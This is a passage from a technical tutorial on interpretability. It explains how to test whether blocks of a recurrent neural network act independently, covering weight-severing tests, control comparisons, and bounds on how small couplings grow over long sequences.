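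With two blocks and fixed inputs, a single run with both connections cut tests both directions of influence. Once W_BA is zero, nothing from A reaches B, so B's divergence is the same whether or not the analyst also cuts W_AB. This no longer holds with three or more blocks, and the analyst has to cut the connections in separate runs to find which ones matter.

The intact network may itself fail on the longer sequences because it reaches states that training never covered, as Buitrago Ruiz and Gu propose. Its performance therefore belongs on the same plot as the divergence. Otherwise, a small divergence at step 10,000 might show only that two failing networks have similar hidden states.

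### Free-running and clamped tests

The procedure above is a free-running test, because each severed block continues from its own previous state, including any error in it. In a clamped test, the analyst restores the stored intact state before every step, so only the error from that one step appears:

```
free-running:  b̃_t = φ(W_BB b̃_{t−1} + U_B x_t)
clamped:       b̂_t = φ(W_BB b_{t−1} + U_B x_t)
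```

A split can pass the clamped test and fail the free-running one. Suppose that A stores +1 or −1 throughout each sequence, with equal probability, and that B follows

```
b_t = 0.99 b_{t−1} + 0.01 a_{t−1} + x_t
```

where the inputs are independent random numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, and B starts at 0. After severing, the errors are:

| Step | Clamped error | Free-running error | Clamped, scaled | Free-running, scaled |
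|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.63 | 0.01 | 0.69 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.82 |

With a tolerance of 5%, the clamped test passes and the free-running test fails at all three steps. The scaled clamped error falls over the sequence because B's normal variation grows.

Engineers who fit models to physical systems know this problem well. *A Bird's Eye View of Nonlinear System Identification* (2019) distinguishes one-step-ahead prediction, where the model receives measured data at every step, from a free run, where it receives its own earlier outputs. *Nonlinear System Identification* (2019) gives a simple example. If a model of a running total ignores a constant C that the real system adds at every step, its one-step error is always C, but its free-running error after t steps is Ct. But free-running error doesn't have to grow. *Semigroup-JEPA*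 (2026) shows that for a linear predictor, this error is exactly the sum of the one-step errors, each transformed by the updates that follow, and these terms can reinforce or cancel one another.

*Nonlinear System Identification* also warns that even a very simple model can predict one step ahead well if the samples are close together in time. Similarly, if B's state changes slowly, a model in which B never changed would have a small clamped error relative to B's normal variation. It is fairer to compare the clamped error with B's typical change in one step. In the example, that change is about 0.1, so the clamped error is 10% of it and no longer looks negligible.

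The clamped test is still useful for finding when the coupling acts. Krause, Cook and colleagues (2022), in *Operative dimensions in unconstrained connectivity of recurrent neural networks*, used both kinds of measurement on networks of 100 tanh units. Starting from states that the intact network visits, they measured how much removing part of the recurrent matrix changed the next state. They also measured how far the removal moved the whole trajectory. In one task, the network had to add up one of two noisy signals and report whether the total was positive or negative.

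In one network studied by Krause and colleagues, keeping the 60 strongest directions of the recurrent matrix preserved the trajectories in the two conditions they examined. Adding the 61st made trials that should have ended at one answer end at the other. The two reduced networks behaved very differently only in the region the state passes through at the start of a trial, but later updates could not correct the mistake. Averaging the clamped error over the whole trial would have diluted this brief difference, so the analyst should plot the error at each step. The starting states also matter, since Krause and colleagues were much worse at identifying which parts of the matrix the network needed when they measured one-step changes at random states instead of visited ones.

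If the network normally receives its own outputs as inputs, a free-running test on stored inputs is still partly clamped. A full test lets the severed network generate its own sequence. *ROTE* (2026), a benchmark for memorizing sequences of symbols, shows why the two tests can give different results. The chance of reproducing a sequence exactly is the product of the chances of getting each symbol right, given that all the earlier ones were right. If each of those chances is 99%, the chance of reproducing 100 symbols exactly is about 37%.

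### Replacing the cut input with its average

Setting W_BA to zero removes everything that B received from A, including any constant part. In the earlier example of a block A that supplied only a fixed offset, severing makes B drift just as zeroing A did. To separate a lost constant from a lost signal, the analyst runs the severed network again with the average input added back:

```
b̃_t = φ(W_BB b̃_{t−1} + W_BA ā + U_B x_t)
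```

Here ā is A's average activity in the intact network. If the divergence disappears, B can be studied alone with a slightly different bias. If it remains, B depended on variation in A's activity.

Cutting a weight, like ablating a unit, replaces a signal with zero, which is often not a neutral value. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) shows how to measure how far zero is from neutral. Suppose a unit's activity is 3 in one condition and 5 in another. The midpoint is 4, and each real value is 1 away from it. Zero is 4 away, on the same side as 3, so setting the unit to zero resembles an exaggerated signal for the first condition. Cutting a weight from the unit has the same effect on the receiving block. Zero is neutral only if the midpoint is zero, which the paper reports is rare for units that specialize in a task.

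The information left in the control depends on which average is used. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that an average removes information that varies across the reference inputs and keeps what they have in common. If all the test sequences come from one task, ā still contains information about which task it is. If the analyst uses a separate average for each step, ā can still contain information about how many steps have passed. A single average over many tasks and steps therefore tests more strictly whether B depends on a signal from A, but it may also push B into states it never normally enters.

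### Cutting equal weight inside the blocks

Networks range from tolerating almost any small cut to tolerating almost none. Hawes and Nolan (2026), in *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks*, multiplied all the recurrent weights of a trained navigation network by 1.1, and the share of rewards it collected fell to 12.8%. The effect of severing the blocks should therefore be compared with that of an equally large cut elsewhere. The usual comparison removes randomly selected weights inside the blocks with the same Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights) as E, and repeats this for several selections.

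If cutting the weights between blocks makes the hidden state diverge much less than cuts of the same size elsewhere, the weights between blocks matter unusually little for their size. If neither causes any divergence, the blocks may still pass the test of independence, but this isn't evidence that the boundary between them is special, because the other cuts would pass too.

A poorly matched control can make this comparison meaningless. In *Structure is not mechanism*, randomly chosen rows of weights had only 3–8% of the norm of the row under test, so the paper added a stricter comparison with the largest other rows in the same layer. Matching only the total norm can also match one large weight with hundreds of small ones. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) avoids this in a language model by sorting each matrix's weights into ten bins by size, then removing as many random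 weights from each bin as the targeted cut did. *Spectral Tail Interventions in Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) instead subtracts a random matrix with the same nonzero singular values as the targeted change, so the two have the same norm, rank and largest possible effect on a vector of a given length.

Even then, equal weights may not transmit equal signals, because a large weight from a silent unit transmits nothing. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) removed single directions from a network's activity and, as one control, removed random directions along which the activity varied by a similar amount. The equivalent control here is to cut weights inside the blocks, chosen so that the removed input varies about as much as W_BA a_{t−1} does.

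### Keeping the readout fixed

Keeping the original readout after severing the weights tests whether the network still does what it did when intact. The analyst could instead fit a new readout to the altered hidden states, which would often improve accuracy but would test only whether the state still contains the information needed for the task.

The two answers can differ completely. Jiang gives the example of a network that stores the same value twice, as h = (y, y), and uses only the first copy in its later computation. Deleting that copy ruins performance, but a new decoder can recover the value perfectly from the second copy. Jiang saw the same pattern in networks trained to track how deeply brackets are nested. Deleting the direction that a decoder used lowered task accuracy by close to a third, but a newly fitted decoder was as accurate as the original.

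### Comparing state divergence with output divergence

The output divergence is the size of C(h_t − h̃_t), or of each block's part of it, divided by the output's normal variation. It can be much larger or smaller than the state divergence. Suppose a block's state varies with a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 0.1 in another, and the readout uses only the second. An error of 0.1 in the second direction is about 1% of the state's normal variation but 100% of the output's. An error of 5 in the first direction is half the state's normal variation but does not affect the current output.

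In *Aligned and oblique dynamics in recurrent neural networks*, Schuessler, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues (2023) trained networks to produce a signal that rotates clockwise or counterclockwise. When the readout weights started small, the two directions in state space with the most activity were enough to reconstruct the output almost perfectly (R² = 0.99). When the weights started large, the same reconstruction failed (R² = 0.005), and it took eight directions to exceed an R² of 0.9, although five contained 90% of the variance. In a network trained from large readout weights, state divergence therefore mostly measures activity that the readout ignores.

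State divergence and output divergence cannot replace each other as measurements. A block with a large state divergence and a correct output is not independent, because the definition used here includes the state, and the error may reach the output later. A small state divergence with a large output divergence means the off-block weights affect a low-activity part of the state that the readout depends on.

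### Schur coordinates

Dräger applied a free-running test to groups of directions instead of groups of units. The directions come from the Schur decomposition, which rewrites any real recurrent matrix as

```
W = Q T Qᵀ
```

Q rotates the hidden state into new, mutually perpendicular directions (and may also reflect it). In the new coordinates, T describes how the directions affect one another, and all its entries below the diagonal are zero, apart from some within 2×2 blocks on the diagonal. Influence through T therefore runs only one way, from later directions to earlier ones. A case with two directions is

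```
T = | 0.9  0.5 |
    | 0    0.3 |
```

In a linear network without input, the first direction keeps 90% of its activity at each step and the second keeps 30%. These diagonal entries are the eigenvalues of W. The 0.5 is a one-way coupling from the second direction to the first. If the network starts with activity of 1 in the second direction only, the first direction reaches 0.5, 0.6 and 0.585 over the next three steps. Without the coupling, the first direction would stay at zero, but the eigenvalues would still be 0.9 and 0.3. In larger matrices, each 2×2 block represents two directions, and activity rotates between them.

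Couplings like the 0.5 are called nonnormal. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) removes them from linear approximations of a transformer's layers while keeping the eigenvalues fixed, and reports that this largely eliminates a bottleneck in how signals pass through the layers. Eigenvalues alone can therefore leave out much of what a matrix does.

Dräger chose Schur coordinates over eigenvectors because eigenvectors can be almost parallel, which makes the results of removing a component unstable. The Schur form depends on the order of the eigenvalues, so Dräger sorted them from largest to smallest in absolute value. Directions whose eigenvalue was at least 90% as large as the biggest formed the leading group, R, and the others formed the complement, C. This divides the nonnormal couplings into three groups:

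| Group | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| T_RR | Leading directions | Leading directions |
| T_C→R | Complement | Leading directions |
| T_CC | Complement | Complement |

T has no couplings from the leading directions to the complement, so there is no fourth group. Removing T_C→R is therefore equivalent to cutting the weights between two blocks, while the other two removals cut weights inside a block. As with any rotated blocks, tanh can still mix the directions.

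For each removal, Dräger set one group of entries in T to zero, rotated the matrix back and ran the network with its original input and readout weights. Dräger measured the output but did not measure the divergence of the hidden state.

### Single removals on four tasks

The 72-unit copying network has 64 leading directions, the same as the number of signs it has to store. As reported earlier, removing T_RR lowered accuracy over the 128 replayed steps to 0.876, and removing T_C→R lowered it to 0.639. Removing T_CC left it at 1.00. Moving the 90% threshold to 85% or 95% did not change the size of the groups or the results for the two removals that Dräger rechecked, T_CC and T_C→R.

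The harmless removal also cut the fewest couplings. The eight complement directions have at most 28 couplings among themselves, compared with 512 from the complement to the leading directions. Accuracy depends only on signs, so the hidden state may have changed without affecting the score.

Dräger trained a second 72-unit network on the same task with a constraint (the Cayley construction) that keeps out nonnormal couplings. This network solved the task almost without them, and the tested removals had little effect on it. So the first network's solution depends on couplings that the task itself does not require.

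The other three tasks used networks of 64 units, with three training runs for each task. In the flip-flop task, the network remembers the latest pulse on each of three channels. In sine generation, it produces a wave at a frequency set by a cue. In context-dependent integration, it adds up whichever signal a context cue selects. Dräger measured error as the share of the target's variance that the output fails to explain, so 0 is perfect and 1 is as bad as always giving the average answer. The increases below are means with standard errors:

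| Task | Intact error | Increase without T_C→R | Increase without T_CC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip-flop | 0.0048 | 0.0945 ± 0.0094 | 0.0496 ± 0.0054 |
| Sine generation | 0.0036 | 1.73 ± 0.34 | 2.08 ± 0.23 |
| Context-dependent integration | 0.0104 | 0.37 ± 0.16 | 0.94 ± 0.03 |

Removing T_C→R raised the flip-flop networks' error to about 20 times its original level, but they still explained about 90% of the variance. In sine generation, either removal made the output less accurate than a constant. Removing T_CC did not reduce accuracy in the copying task, but it did the most damage in context-dependent integration. Removing T_RR impaired copying but had almost no effect on flip-flop or sine generation. Each set of weights was therefore needed in at least one task, and cutting weights between groups was not always worse than cutting weights within one.

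Dräger calls the harmless removals "candidate approximate functional invariances" and limits the claim to the tasks and networks tested. The experiments trained one-layer tanh networks of similar sizes on simple tasks, with few training runs, and did not include gated networks or large sequence models. Dräger also suggests that simple tasks may use only a few directions of the hidden state, so a removal could be harmless because it misses those directions rather than because the coupling has no role in the computation. Dräger did not measure how the removed couplings line up with the network's activity and readout, which would be needed to tell these explanations apart.

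### Weight size and effect

The clamped error in one step is at most the norm of W_BA times the norm of a_{t−1}, because the slopes of tanh and ReLU never exceed 1. But in trained networks, the size of the cut weights has been a poor guide to the effect of the cut over a whole run.

Dräger also divided each increase in error by the share of T's norm that the cut removed. For sine generation, the result was 21.1 for T_C→R and 12.3 for T_CC. Given the increases in the table, T_C→R must have made up about 8% of the norm and T_CC about 17%. Cutting T_C→R therefore removed about half as much of the norm as cutting T_CC but increased the error 83% as much, and the difference between the two increases was well within the standard errors.

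Krause and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they rebuilt recurrent matrices from a limited number of directions. In an example network for context-dependent integration, they needed the 88 strongest of 100 directions to restore performance. When they instead chose directions by their effect on the next state, measured at states the network visited, 15 were enough on average. *Structure is not mechanism* reports that, among neighboring rows of weights, the larger ones can even have less causal importance.

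The clearest case of weak couplings with a large effect is Hawes and Nolan's navigation network, a 512-unit ReLU network that had to move along a track and stop in a reward zone. On half of the trials no cue marked the zone, so the network had to work out its position from its speed. Hawes and Nolan divided the recurrent matrix into modes, ordered by strength. Activity in the first two modes followed the position on the track, and their inputs from later modes were weak and spread out. Removing those inputs to either of the first two modes reduced reward on uncued trials to 0%, whereas removing inputs to later modes left it above 99%.

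When the speed changed suddenly, the estimate of position was wrong for one step, and the weak inputs from the later modes corrected it on the next. With only the first two modes left in the matrix, the error remained.

Hawes and Nolan ran the cutting experiment at half the speeds used in training, where correction matters more. At the training speeds, a network with only the five strongest modes still collected more than 75% of rewards. At half speed, even a network with 128 modes collected no rewards on uncued trials. An analyst who cuts the weights between blocks should vary the inputs as well as the sequence length, because weights that seem dispensable under training conditions may correct errors under other conditions.

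## How a small coupling grows over a long sequence

Cutting the off-block weights introduces a small error at every step, and the network carries each error into later steps. Over a long sequence, the total error depends less on the size of the cut weights than on whether the blocks shrink, preserve or amplify earlier errors.

### A bound on the divergence

Compare the intact and severed networks on the same input:

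```
intact:   h_t = φ(D h_{t−1} + E h_{t−1} + U x_t)
severed:  h̃_t = φ(D h̃_{t−1} + U x_t)
```

Suppose that φ never moves two numbers further apart, which is true of tanh and ReLU. Let g be the norm of D, the largest factor by which D can lengthen any vector, and suppose that the off-block input E h_{t−1} never has a length above ε. (Here ε limits what leaks in one step. It is not the tolerance in the definition of independence.) At each step, D stretches the old error by at most g, and the missing input adds at most ε. The divergence d_t = ‖h_t − h̃_t‖ therefore satisfies

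```
d_t ≤ g d_{t−1} + ε
```

Both networks start from the same state, so d_0 = 0. Applying the inequality T times gives

```
d_T ≤ ε (1 + g + g² + … + g^{T−1}) = ε (1 − g^T) / (1 − g)
```

or εT when g = 1. With ε = 0.01, the bound takes these values:

| Norm g | T = 10 | T = 100 | T = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.065 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| 1.1 | 0.16 | 1,378 | 2.5 × 10⁴⁰ |

At ten steps the three cases look much alike, so a short test can hardly tell them apart.

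The largest one-step error from the clamped test can be used as ε if the claim covers only the sequences tested. D is block-diagonal, so g is the larger of the norms of W_AA and W_BB. For a bound on block B alone, g can be the norm of W_BB, and ε can be an upper bound on the length of W_BA a_{t−1}.

Chen, Li and Zhao (2019), in *On Generalization Bounds of a Family of Recurrent Neural Networks*, study how well a trained network's performance carries over to new sequences. They use the same geometric sum to limit how far apart two networks with different weights can drift on the same input. They also use the fact that tanh keeps every unit between −1 and 1, which stops their bound from growing exponentially when the norm exceeds 1. This range also means that the states of two 100-unit tanh networks can never be more than 20 apart, so a divergence of 1,378 is impossible. A divergence near 20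 would still mean that the severed network's state was unrelated to the intact one's.

ReLU has no such ceiling. *Generalization and Risk Bounds for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Cheng, Huang and Ma, 2024) covers this case with a bound that contains a further sum, which we can write as 1 + 2r + 3r² + …, where r is an upper limit on how much the recurrent matrix can stretch a vector. When r = 1, this sum grows roughly as T²/2, because activity in a ReLU network can itself grow and increase the amount that leaks. If block A counts steps and block B adds up 0.01 times the count, B has received 0.01 at step 2 but a total of 49.5 by step 100. A value of ε measured on short sequences would be far too small here.

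*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation* (2025) points out that no finite bound can cover every sequence length when a network keeps amplifying small disturbances. But the formula gives a worst case, reached only if the leaks all point the same way, along a direction that D stretches by the full factor g at every step, and φ passes them on undiminished. A large norm-based bound therefore leaves open whether the blocks are strongly coupled.

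### Three linear couplings of the same size

Now take two linear units, A and B, with A starting at 1, B starting at 0 and no further input. Each of these matrices has off-block weights of about 0.01:

```
symmetric          rotation             one-way, fading
| 1     0.01 |     | cos θ  −sin θ |    | 0.9   0   |
| 0.01  1    |     | sin θ   cos θ |    | 0.01  0.9 |      (θ = 0.01)
```

Without the coupling, B would stay at zero. With it, B takes these values:

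| Coupling | Step 1 | Step 10 | Step 100 | Step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | 0.01 | 0.10 | 1.17 | 10,480 |
| Rotation | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.84 | −0.54 |
| One-way, fading | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.00003 | 0 |

In the symmetric case, each unit would hold its value forever without the coupling. The coupling multiplies the sum of the two values by 1.01 at each step and their difference by 0.99, so the network's total activity grows as 1.01^T while it gradually loses the distinction between its two memories. After 100 steps, the sum has grown from 1 to 2.70 and the difference has shrunk from 1 to 0.37, so A holds 1.54 and B holds 1.17.

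The rotation differs from the symmetric case mainly in the sign of one weight. A's value at step t is cos(0.01t) and B's is sin(0.01t). After about 157 steps, a quarter turn, A is at zero and B holds everything that A started with. The length of the state has not changed, so an analyst who monitored only overall activity would miss the transfer. Without the off-block weights, A would still hold 0.99. The divergence is 1.41, close to the bound of 1.56, so the actual divergence can come close to the worst case. Gu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Divisive Normalization Shapes Low-Rank Slow Manifolds for Continuous Working Memory*, also found rotations that barely fade in trained networks that keep track of an angle by adding up its changes.

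With the one-way coupling, both units lose 10% of their activity at each step. For a weight c from A to B, the effect on B is

```
b_t = c · t · 0.9^(t−1)
```

The factor t appears because activity can cross from A to B at any of t steps, and every route includes the same number of decays. The effect peaks at steps 9 and 10, at about 3.9c, and then fades. If an input keeps A at 1 instead, B's error settles at 10c, which equals the limit given by the bound.

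This rise before the decay is called transient amplification. With c = 1, an activity of 1 in A raises the activity in B to 3.9, although both eigenvalues are 0.9. Dräger cites several neuroscience studies in which such couplings shape a network's brief responses.

A longer chain delays the peak. If B feeds a third unit through another weight c, the effect on that unit peaks at about 28.5c² at steps 19 and 20. In *A recurrent neural network without chaos*, Laurent and von Brecht (2016) prove an upper bound of the same form for a stack of layers. Activity in layer ℓ is at most a constant times (1 + k)^(ℓ−1) Θ^k at k steps after the input stops, where Θ is below 1. They also fed 1,000 words of text to a two-layer network with 224 units and then set its input to zero. The slowest units in the first layer kept information for about 10 to 20 steps, and those in the second for about 100. So influence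 that passes through several blocks can still be rising when a short test ends.

### A leak into the running maximum

The pair of neurons that ARC found in M_{16,10} stores the largest number so far, and without a leak it does so exactly. Suppose that neuron 2 also receives a small constant input ε from the rest of the network. The leak is invented for illustration. If the pair's stored value is m and the next input is x, then

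```
neuron 2:      ReLU(m + ε) = m + ε
neuron 4:      ReLU(x − m) = max(m, x) − m
stored value:  max(m, x) + ε
```

The next table uses ε = 0.05:

| Step | Input | True maximum | Stored value | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 | 0.05 |
| 3 | −0.3 | 1.2 | 1.30 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.35 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.40 | 0.10 |
| 6 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.05 | 0.05 |

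The error grows by ε at each step until an input exceeds the stored value, which resets the error to ε. The input of 1.3 at step 5 is a new maximum, but the stored value has already risen to 1.35, so neuron 4 stays at zero and the pair doesn't store the new input. In effect, the pair adds ε to every input for each step since it arrived and stores the largest total.

Resets also become rarer as the sequence goes on. If the inputs are independent draws from one distribution, the chance that the input at step t is a new maximum is 1/t. The largest input is equally likely to be at any position, so the average error after T steps is at least about ε(T + 1)/2. This is 5.5ε for the ten-step sequences this network was trained on, and about 500ε for sequences of 1,000 steps.

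A leak of the opposite sign would make the stored value decrease, and the pair would eventually accept a number smaller than the true maximum.

The effect of an error in the stored value depends on which other neurons use that value. Neuron 7 subtracts the latest input from the stored value, so it carries the whole error. Neuron 6 carries most of the same error, so a readout that subtracts one neuron from the other would cancel most of it.

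### Leaks with random signs

In a block that retains its errors, leaks of size ε add up fastest when they all have the same sign, reaching εT after T steps. If each step adds +ε or −ε at random, the leaks partly cancel. The squared error then averages ε²T, so the typical error is ε√T. With ε = 0.01, the typical error is 0.1 after 100 steps, compared with 1 for same-sign leaks, and 1 after 10,000 steps, compared with 100.

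Real leaks probably fall between the two, because a block's activity usually changes gradually. If a leak's sign stays the same for k steps at a time, the typical error is about ε√(kT). For ε = 0.01, k = 25 and T = 100, this is 0.5, half the worst case.

A ReLU can also turn leaks that average zero into errors with a nonzero average. Suppose a unit starts at zero, holds its value and receives a random leak of either +0.01 or −0.01 at each step. Its activity can't go below zero, so negative leaks have no effect when it is at zero, and its expected activity after 100 steps is 0.075.

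These differences determine how much an analyst gains from finding a smaller leak. The next table shows how many steps pass before the error reaches 0.1, using the typical size for random signs and the bound for the growing case:

| What the block does with errors | Leak of 0.001 | Leak of 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinks them by 10% a step | never | never |
| Holds them, random signs | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
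| Holds them, same sign | 100 | 1,000 |
| Enlarges them by 5% a step | 37 | 81 |

Reducing the coupling to one-tenth of its size lets the blocks be treated as independent for ten times as long if the receiving block retains errors of one sign. The same reduction adds only 44 steps if that block enlarges errors.

### Units that switch on and off

In a ReLU network, the effective recurrent matrix changes from step to step, because a unit that is off passes nothing on. The running-maximum pair shows how misleading the fixed weights can be. Its recurrent matrix and the effective matrix while neuron 4 is off are

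```
neuron 4 on:   |  1   1 |      neuron 4 off:  | 1  1 |
               | −1  −1 |                     | 0  0 |
```

While neuron 4 is off, the pair holds an error unchanged. When a new maximum turns neuron 4 on, an error of +0.1 in neuron 2 produces an error of −0.1 in neuron 4, and the two cancel in the stored value. Neither the eigenvalues nor the norm of the full matrix describes this behavior. Both eigenvalues are zero, which suggests that any error vanishes within two steps, while the norm is 2, so the bound allows errors to double at every step.

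Switching can also enlarge errors. Suppose A and B each receive twice the other's previous activity, and the inputs turn them on alternately. The effective matrix at any single step has only zero eigenvalues. Yet an error of 0.01 in A becomes 0.02 in B, then 0.04 in A, and keeps doubling. To detect this growth, the analyst has to multiply the matrices along the whole sequence, as Keane did for M_{16,10}.

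A unit that is off can hide a growing error for a while. If its total input is −0.3 and the error adds 0.01 per step, the unit stays off for 30 steps and then starts to respond.

### Trained networks with fading memory

In some trained networks, disturbances fade quickly while the network is processing input. Laurent and von Brecht trained an LSTM with 228 hidden units on text and ran it from two very different starting states. When both runs received the same words, the hidden unit they plotted took the same values in both runs after about 70 steps. If the other units behave similarly, a small leak would fade over roughly that time, and the total error would come only from the last 70 or so leaks.

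The same network behaved differently without input. Laurent and von Brecht started two runs with hidden values no more than 10⁻⁷ apart, and the runs agreed at first but then separated completely. A coupling that is harmless while the network reads text could therefore become important when the input stops.

Not every trained network amplifies a small coupling over time. *How Chaotic Are Recurrent Neural Networks?* (2020) examined about 15,000 runs in each of its settings and found no chaotic behavior in well-trained simple recurrent networks or LSTMs, with or without input. Without input, every run settled into a fixed state. Since two sets of experiments on trained language models disagree, the analyst should measure how errors grow in the network being studied, using the kind of input it will receive.

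### Networks that hold a value

Networks that must remember a quantity cannot forget everything quickly. In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) trained four types of recurrent network to classify reviews as positive or negative. The networks stored a running estimate of the sentiment as a position along a line of nearly fixed states, called a line attractor. Words like "amazing" and "horrible" moved the state in opposite directions along the line, while neutral words hardly moved it.

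Linearizing a network's update near a fixed state shows how long a disturbance there lasts. A direction with eigenvalue λ has a time constant of |1/log|λ||, which is the number of steps a fading disturbance takes to shrink to about 37% of its size. In an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, the slowest direction had a time constant of about 1,000 words, the next two had about 100, and all the others faded faster.

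The average review was about 175 words long. Over that length, a steady leak of ε per word would add up to about 161ε in a direction with a time constant of 1,000, and 83ε in one with a time constant of 100. In a direction with a time constant of 10, it would never exceed about 10.5ε. The same leak can therefore have a large effect in one direction of a network and very little in another.

The same analysis can also show which leaks matter. Each slow direction has a left eigenvector, which determines how much of an incoming signal the network retains, and a right eigenvector, which determines where the retained part appears. The two can differ considerably. The analyst can project the off-block input E h_{t−1} at each step onto the left eigenvector of the slowest direction. If the projection is near zero, that direction retains almost none of the leak, even if the leak is large.

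Off-block weights can also change the memory itself. Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Continuous Attractor*, give an example with two units that inhibit each other. In their continuous-time model, the activities follow

```
dx₁/dt = −x₁ + ReLU(1 − w x₂)
dx₂/dt = −x₂ + ReLU(1 − w x₁)
```

With w = 1, any two nonnegative activities that add up to 1 stay as they are, so the network can store any value along that line. Subtracting the equations shows that, while both units are active, the difference x₁ − x₂ changes at a rate of (w − 1) times itself. With w = 0.99, this difference slowly fades and every stored value drifts to the middle, while with w = 1.01 it slowly grows until one unit shuts off, leaving two stable states. Cutting the weights between the units (w = 0) would send both activities to 1 and erase the memory, so these two units can't be studied as separate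 blocks.

Almost any small change to the weights destroys a perfect line or ring of fixed states. Under conditions that Ságodi and colleagues set out, a nearby line or ring survives, and the state drifts slowly along it. They prove that the average memory error after time t is at most t times the fastest drift speed, which is the same linear growth as in the bound with g = 1. The size of the line or ring also caps the error. For example, the error in a stored angle cannot exceed 180°.

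The drift can end in very different places. When Ságodi and colleagues added random changes to the weights of a six-neuron ring, between 2 and 12 fixed states remained. The number depended on the pattern of the changes and stayed the same across a range of their sizes. They also trained networks to remember an angle for 256 steps. Networks with similar errors at 256 steps could have very different errors later, because each network eventually settles into a fixed state, and some networks had many more fixed states than others. The long-run error was roughly inversely proportional to the number of fixed states.

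Gu and colleagues ran trained networks for up to 2,048 steps and found a trade-off. One design could store an angle almost anywhere on a smooth ring, but random disturbances moved its state along the ring, and its error kept growing when it had to add up changes in angle. GRUs and LSTMs divided the ring into separate stable states. This caused a small rounding error, but the network returned to its stable state after a small disturbance, so the long-run error stayed bounded. By the same reasoning, a weak signal leaking into such a network would cause a small, steady error until the signal became strong enough to push the state to the next stable value.

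### Chaotic networks and Lyapunov exponents

In a chaotic network, small differences between two runs grow exponentially until the network's nonlinearity limits them. The largest Lyapunov exponent measures the growth rate. If u_0 is a tiny disturbance and J_t is the Jacobian at step t, then

```
u_t = J_t J_{t−1} … J_1 u_0
λ_max = limit of (1/t) log(‖u_t‖ / ‖u_0‖) as t grows
```

for almost any choice of u_0. Over a long run, the disturbance grows or shrinks roughly as e^(λ_max·t). A negative exponent means that small errors fade, and a positive one means that they grow. With an exponent near zero, the network can hold them for a long time.

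The exponent describes long-run behavior, so it can miss transient amplification. In the one-way example with c = 1, the exponent is log 0.9, or about −0.105, but a disturbance that starts in A grows at an average rate of about 0.136 per step over the first ten steps. *KPFlow* (2025) describes a finite-time exponent as a measure of stability over a limited time along a chosen trajectory. This exponent would reflect the early growth, so it is better for claims about sequences of a fixed length.

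Engelken, Wolf and Abbott (2020), in *Lyapunov spectra of chaotic recurrent neural networks*, calculated all the Lyapunov exponents of large tanh networks with random weights. Such networks become chaotic when their coupling strength exceeds 1. Coupling strength is the standard deviation of the weights times the square root of the number of units. Just above this threshold, errors grow slowly. At a strength of 1.2, an approximate formula gives a largest exponent of 0.02 per time constant of a unit, so an error takes about 50 time constants to grow by a factor of 2.7.

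Strong, varying input can suppress the chaos. Engelken and colleagues attribute this to two effects. The input pushes more units towards their limits, where they respond less to small changes, and it makes successive Jacobians less alike, so a disturbance is less likely to keep growing in the same direction. This fits Laurent and von Brecht's finding that their LSTM was chaotic only without input. An analyst who tests with unusually strong or varied inputs may therefore underestimate how far the blocks would diverge on weaker or steadier ones.

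Training also changes the exponents. When Engelken and colleagues trained a chaotic network to produce a sine wave, its largest exponent became zero, because a shift in the wave's timing neither shrinks nor grows. If a leak advanced the wave slightly at each step, the timing error would therefore keep growing. In another task, one of the three training methods they compared gave a clearly more negative largest exponent than the other two, so knowing the task is not enough to predict how a leak will behave.

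Some tasks seem to require networks in which small errors grow. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) cites a result by Mikhaeil and colleagues that networks trained to reproduce chaotic signals must have diverging gradients. Gradients and disturbances involve the same products of Jacobians, so in such a network the effect of even a tiny coupling between blocks would probably grow until the states with and without the coupling had little in common.

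On ordinary prediction tasks, networks that forget slowly may perform better. In *On Lyapunov Exponents for RNNs*, Vogt, Shlizerman and colleagues (2020) trained 60 LSTMs to predict the next character in *War and Peace*, varying the learning rate and the amount of dropout (randomly silencing units during training). Networks with a largest Lyapunov exponent closer to zero predicted better. Vogt and colleagues suggest that slower dynamics let training use information from further back, but they did not verify this. On motion-capture data, performance was related to the average of all the exponents instead. If the pattern for text holds more widely, the networks that perform best will also tend to retain leaks between blocks for longest.

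A negative exponent guarantees recovery only from small enough disturbances. Engelken and colleagues note that trained networks often have several stable patterns of activity. A network can return to its original pattern after every small test disturbance, yet switch permanently to another once a leak grows large enough.

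## Conditions under which the error stays bounded

Measuring how errors grow in one network, on one set of inputs, gives no guarantee for other inputs or longer sequences. Theorems from economics, probabilistic inference and control theory give such guarantees, under assumptions about how the parts behave alone and how they connect. Most of these theorems were developed for other systems, so their assumptions only partly fit trained recurrent networks.

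### Near-decomposability

Ando and Simon (1961), in *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems*, studied systems whose variables form groups with strong links inside each group and weak links between groups. Such a system behaves approximately like a set of independent subsystems in the short run and like an "aggregate" system with one variable per subsystem in the long run.

Their example is a building with good insulation between rooms and poor insulation between the cubicles in each room. Within hours, the cubicles in a room reach nearly the same temperature, almost regardless of what happens in other rooms. Over several days, the temperatures of the rooms even out too, and by then one thermometer per room is enough to describe the building's temperatures.

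A small Markov chain shows the same two phases. A Markov chain moves at random between states, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. Let states 1 and 2 form pair A, and states 3 and 4 form pair B:

| | To 1 | To 2 | To 3 | To 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
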